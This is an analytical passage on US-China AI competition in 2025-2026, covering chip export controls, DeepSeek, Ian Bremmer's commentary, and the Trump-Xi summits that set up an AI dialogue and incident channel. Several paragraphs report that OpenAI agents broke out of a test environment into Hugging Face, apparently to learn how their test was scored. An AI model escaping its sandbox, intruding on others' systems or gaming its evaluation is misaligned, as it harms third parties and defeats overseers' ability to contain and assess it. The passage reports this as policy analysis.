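Much of this disagreement comes from judging the controls by different goals. If the aim was to prevent China from producing a model close to the frontier, DeepSeek showed that they failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* draws that conclusion and adds that better algorithms would keep improving models even under the most effective hardware controls. If the aim was to make Chinese laboratories slower and smaller than they would otherwise be, V3 doesn't count against the controls, because an efficient company with more chips could have done more. The claim that scarcity caused the efficiency is plausible but unproven, because American developers also have good reason to cut costs and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s.

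Later evidence mostly suggests that limited compute still holds Chinese laboratories back. The New York Times opinion essay *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance* reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a new system on Chinese chips in the summer of 2025. When DeepSeek released a new model late that year, it acknowledged that the model trailed American ones and gave limited compute as the key reason. The essay opposes selling the H200 to China, and DeepSeek has an interest in blaming a chip shortage, but the admission also made its product look worse.

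At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Such a small gap undercuts the hope that chip controls would keep China out of frontier AI, though its persistence also undercuts the idea that DeepSeek had made compute unimportant. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the rules as written, because smuggling and foreign rentals gave Chinese developers chips that the rules were supposed to deny them. Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 purchases makes the gap even harder to interpret. The same essay says Chinese companies were eager to buy the chips, so the government seems willing to leave its laboratories short of compute for a while to build up a domestic chip industry.

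Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, as central to the debate over export controls. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow. Rhodium considers two policies for Washington, a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and thinks a path between them is more likely than either.

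### Clean energy and Pax Silica

Bremmer thinks other technologies besides AI will help decide the rivalry. In his 2024 "State of the World" speech in Japan, he contrasted American strength in AI with China's growing dominance in electric vehicles, solar, wind and next-generation nuclear power. "If we don't want to work with the Chinese, it won't stop them," he said, according to GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer: AI and clean energy are reshaping the US-China rivalry*. Many countries will want both American AI and Chinese energy equipment, so they would lose out by aligning fully with either supplier.

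Pax Silica is an American initiative to strengthen supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals. GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026) reports that Bremmer called it "good" and "overdue" in August 2026. This fits his view that a lack of secure minerals cost Washington its bargaining position in 2025. But he questioned tying the initiative to a choice between American and Chinese technology. He said many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and that Trump's policies "might not have staying power". He also doubted that countries should treat AI as a zero-sum technology, and called for more global coordination.

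Singapore's experience supports the point about staying power. In January 2025 it faced a cap on American chips, which the next administration declined to enforce, and in November 2026 it became one of five countries whose buyers need a new licence. If restricted chips reach China through third countries such as Singapore, Washington can't enforce its controls without asking those countries to police Chinese customers, which already amounts to demanding that they take sides. The United States would therefore have to apply some of the pressure Bremmer warned against in 2026 to keep the leverage he valued in 2025.

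## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026 and the new AI dialogue

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. This is close to the contact Bremmer had called for in 2023. But he spent much of 2026 warning that the two countries were heading for a fight over AI, and he repeated the warning within days of the agreement.

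### A truce without trust

At the Munich Security Conference in February, Bremmer said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI. He also saw no governance framework and no coordination, according to GZERO Media.

Trade relations were calmer than in early 2025, when tariffs passed 100% and China cut off shipments of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. That October, Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, to a truce covering tariffs and export controls. In *What to watch for at the Trump-Xi summit*, a column published as Trump landed in Beijing, Bremmer (2026) wrote that the two countries "still need each other too much to blow the relationship up". China could withhold minerals, and Washington could bargain with pending export-control decisions. But Bremmer warned against mistaking "tactical stability for trust". Both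 countries were racing to remove the dependencies that gave the other leverage, so on his account the truce should weaken as they succeed.

Bremmer expected little from the Beijing summit beyond farm and aircraft purchases, some tariff adjustments and a "Board of Trade" to manage the deficit. He thought the two sides would leave rare earths and technology controls for September. The summit went much as he predicted. The Heritage Foundation (2026) found that both governments had prioritized the truce and announced no new export controls or tariffs. GZERO Media's *Why the US-China summit changed very little* (2026) reports that Bremmer thought the thin results might be good news, because Trump was politically weak at home and could have made major concessions.

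Bremmer's column did not mention AI, which turned out to be the subject of the year's newest agreement. Fudan University thought the Beijing meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's forum of specialists in science and technology relations, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more cautious about the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels. There was little to support Fudan's reading in May, but it looked better by September.

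### From governance to a slowdown

In *The key forces now shaping markets and geopolitics*, Bremmer (2026) predicted in June that worsening relations among major governments would leave AI with "virtually no effective regulation". He saw an arms race between the United States and China, and another among companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The race among companies limits what diplomacy can do, because American laboratories would still have commercial reasons to hurry even if Washington and Beijing stopped fearing each other. Only the US government could restrain them.

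A month later he argued that neither technology companies nor the US government could oversee AI alone. Startups already used Chinese models widely because they were cheaper and increasingly competitive, and GZERO Media reports that he thought this made unilateral regulation ineffective. He wanted governments to monitor AI, tell each other about potential threats and prevent harmful uses. He again cited nuclear weapons and financial crises as precedents.

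"Ineffective" is too strong a word for domestic regulation without Chinese cooperation. The most capable models are still American, so rules that bind only American developers would cover many dangerous abilities when they first appear. Cheap Chinese models weaken such rules by giving users an alternative, and would weaken them further if the capability gap closed, which is a good reason to want Chinese cooperation.

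By the end of August Bremmer had moved closer to people who wanted AI development to slow down. Bill Gates and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had urged the US government to act. In GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), Bremmer said he was "increasingly convinced that they are right", but that this didn't mean a slowdown would happen. In 2023, when he and Suleyman proposed ways to manage the race, they had also doubted that either government would accept a pause.

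Bremmer was alarmed partly by an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He used it to illustrate the "paperclip problem", in which an AI pursues one goal so single-mindedly that it does harm nobody intended. In an August 2026 investigation, the independent evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. That fits his description fairly well, since the agents broke into another organisation's systems in pursuit of a narrow goal.

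He doubted that a slowdown would come because political leaders lacked expertise, companies were unwilling to regulate themselves, and China showed no sign of pausing. Washington showed no sign of pausing either. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

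### Why AI could break the truce

On 10 August Bremmer warned that the likelihood of more decoupling, the separation of the two countries' supply chains, markets and technologies, was "going up and up and up". According to GZERO Media (2026), he saw the biggest risks in areas that move faster than traditional diplomacy, particularly AI and semiconductors.

Bremmer made a fuller argument in his September essay for Project Syndicate. He argues that the truce lasts because each country can damage the other's economy, but that this balance doesn't extend to AI. In his account, cheap Chinese open-weight models provoke American restrictions, which could unsettle an otherwise stable relationship. He concludes that the two governments need a standing dialogue.

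The first step is well supported. Since China's mineral restrictions forced Trump to retreat in 2025, both governments have repeatedly extended the truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Bremmer's claim about AI is convincing if he means models, but as a claim about AI in general it leaves out chips, which dominate the dispute and are already part of the bargaining. Washington can grant or refuse chip licences, and Beijing can approve or block the purchases. Models are harder to trade with. A government that stops exporting minerals can start again next month, and both sides can estimate what the interruption cost. But no government can take back a released open-weight model, and neither side knows how much a lead of a few months is worth.

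He also forecast limits on Chinese users' access to American models and on American users' access to Chinese ones. Some evidence supports the first forecast. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors.

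Distillation gives Washington a reason to control access to models as well as chips, because a Chinese developer with limited compute can learn from the answers of an American model that took far more compute to train. Accounts differ on how much this has helped Chinese companies. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The advisory made an accusation but didn't itself cut off anyone's access.

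The restrictions Washington imposed in November cover chips and rented compute, but not access to models. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. He proposed that American laboratories stay ahead as a defence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not propose stopping Americans from using the models. As of early December, the forecast is therefore partly right about the direction of American policy, but the two-way limits are not in place.

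### What the governments agreed in September

After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments published short accounts of what they had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two accounts side by side, and they are the same in substance. The governments will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a bilateral channel for incidents.

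The American and Chinese texts differ in two places. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use this term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference in terms probably has no practical effect, since the Trump administration uses both for the same thing. It would matter if an official later argued that the channel covered only systems far more capable than today's.

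Both texts refer to a "next" exchange because one had already taken place. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent had focused on the incident channel in those talks. The 2024 Geneva meeting was held separately and led by diplomats and security officials, whereas the new dialogue grew out of tariff negotiations. This gives it access to senior officials but also makes it easier for either side to bring up chips.

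CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Besides the AI channel, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told the network that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Most of the rules for the incident channel were still missing. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

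In the Hugging Face break-in, an American company's agents attacked a platform that developers around the world use, including Chinese ones. It is unclear from the September texts whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing at once, would have had to do so only if the agents had reached a Chinese network, or could have treated the break-in as a private company's security problem. Governments will also be reluctant to report incidents, because a useful warning tells a rival what a system can do and how its developer lost control of it. If the threshold is vague, a government that wants to stay silent can decide that an incident didn't meet it.

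In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, set out three tasks for the November AI dialogue.

- Agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- Decide which incidents governments must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one of them fails to do so.
- Place the talks in a broader framework, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries.

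According to the account, without reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. It also quotes Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September, so both sides planned to work on specifics at the next round. That plausibly explains why the texts have so little detail, though the explanation comes from only one side.

### Shenzhen and the November round

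The next round was supposed to supply those details. In September, Bessent said senior officials would discuss AI risks and the emergency line in Shenzhen in November, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, he said the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

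Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese readout, reported by Xinhua in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named agriculture, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation. The readout also records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue, rules for the incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

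Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. If both governments confirmed this in writing, it would cover far more than their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But both governments published the 2024 statement, while the broader promise rests on Bessent's interview. The Chinese readout mentions human control only in general terms, which doesn't confirm his account.

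Trump's own remarks are just as unclear. On 19 November he opposed global AI regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. The two positions are compatible if he accepts rules he makes with Xi but rejects any that other countries could impose. He didn't say what the joint rules would be.

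It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent may have meant the presidents' meeting, or officials may have held a separate session without publicising it. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. No result has been published, so the questions about thresholds and staffing remain open.

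### Confrontation, narrow talks and the pressure to race

On 28 September, days after the agreement, Bremmer said in a video that the United States and China appeared to be heading towards confrontation instead of cooperation on AI, according to GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026). His earlier statements suggest why the agreement hadn't changed his mind. He thought that the two countries didn't trust each other, that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and that each country was trying to become less vulnerable to the other. An agreement to exchange views lets officials discuss new restrictions, but it doesn't directly address any of these conditions or make new restrictions less likely.

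The events of November only partly fit this expectation. Washington introduced its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which meant more confrontation over AI, as he predicted. But Xi still met Trump at the airport, the presidents discussed AI, and neither government publicly cancelled anything. So far the two countries have kept talking about safety while confronting each other over chips.

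This gives some support to people who want the talks to stay narrow and technical, with export controls off the table. They can point to the stalled talks in Geneva. Singer makes a similar argument in advising continued refusal of "chips for safety". A narrow agenda also requires less trust. For example, engineers can compare methods for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks without settling who should be allowed to buy an H200.

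It will be hard to get China to accept for long that export controls are separate from the AI dialogue. The dialogue began inside trade consultations, where Beijing's negotiators can raise the controls. They can also bargain with minerals, which they had not yet used as effectively at the time of the Geneva talks. Bremmer argues for a standing dialogue but hasn't said whether he would relax export controls to get agreement on safety. The events of 2024 and 2026 suggest that Washington can keep chips out of an exchange about incidents and testing, but would struggle to do so if it asked China for binding limits.

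The dialogue could become more ambitious while remaining technical. Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the incident channel is a good first step but works only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's planned exchange on pre-release testing covers the same subject, but it would only share best practices, not require developers to follow them.

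Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI at the White House, discussed a different obstacle with Bremmer in November. He said that competition with China makes it harder to slow AI development, as Bremmer had come to favour doing in August. Washington can learn through an incident channel that a Chinese model has escaped its developer's control, but not whether Chinese laboratories have slowed their training. Without that knowledge, an American president who asked companies to wait would have to accept the risk that their Chinese rivals were catching up.

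Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead both support Buchanan's diagnosis. They also suggest that the competition is partly a choice. The United States is ahead, and its government could require more testing at home without waiting for Beijing if it accepted a smaller lead, but neither Trump nor Bessent offered to do that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires.
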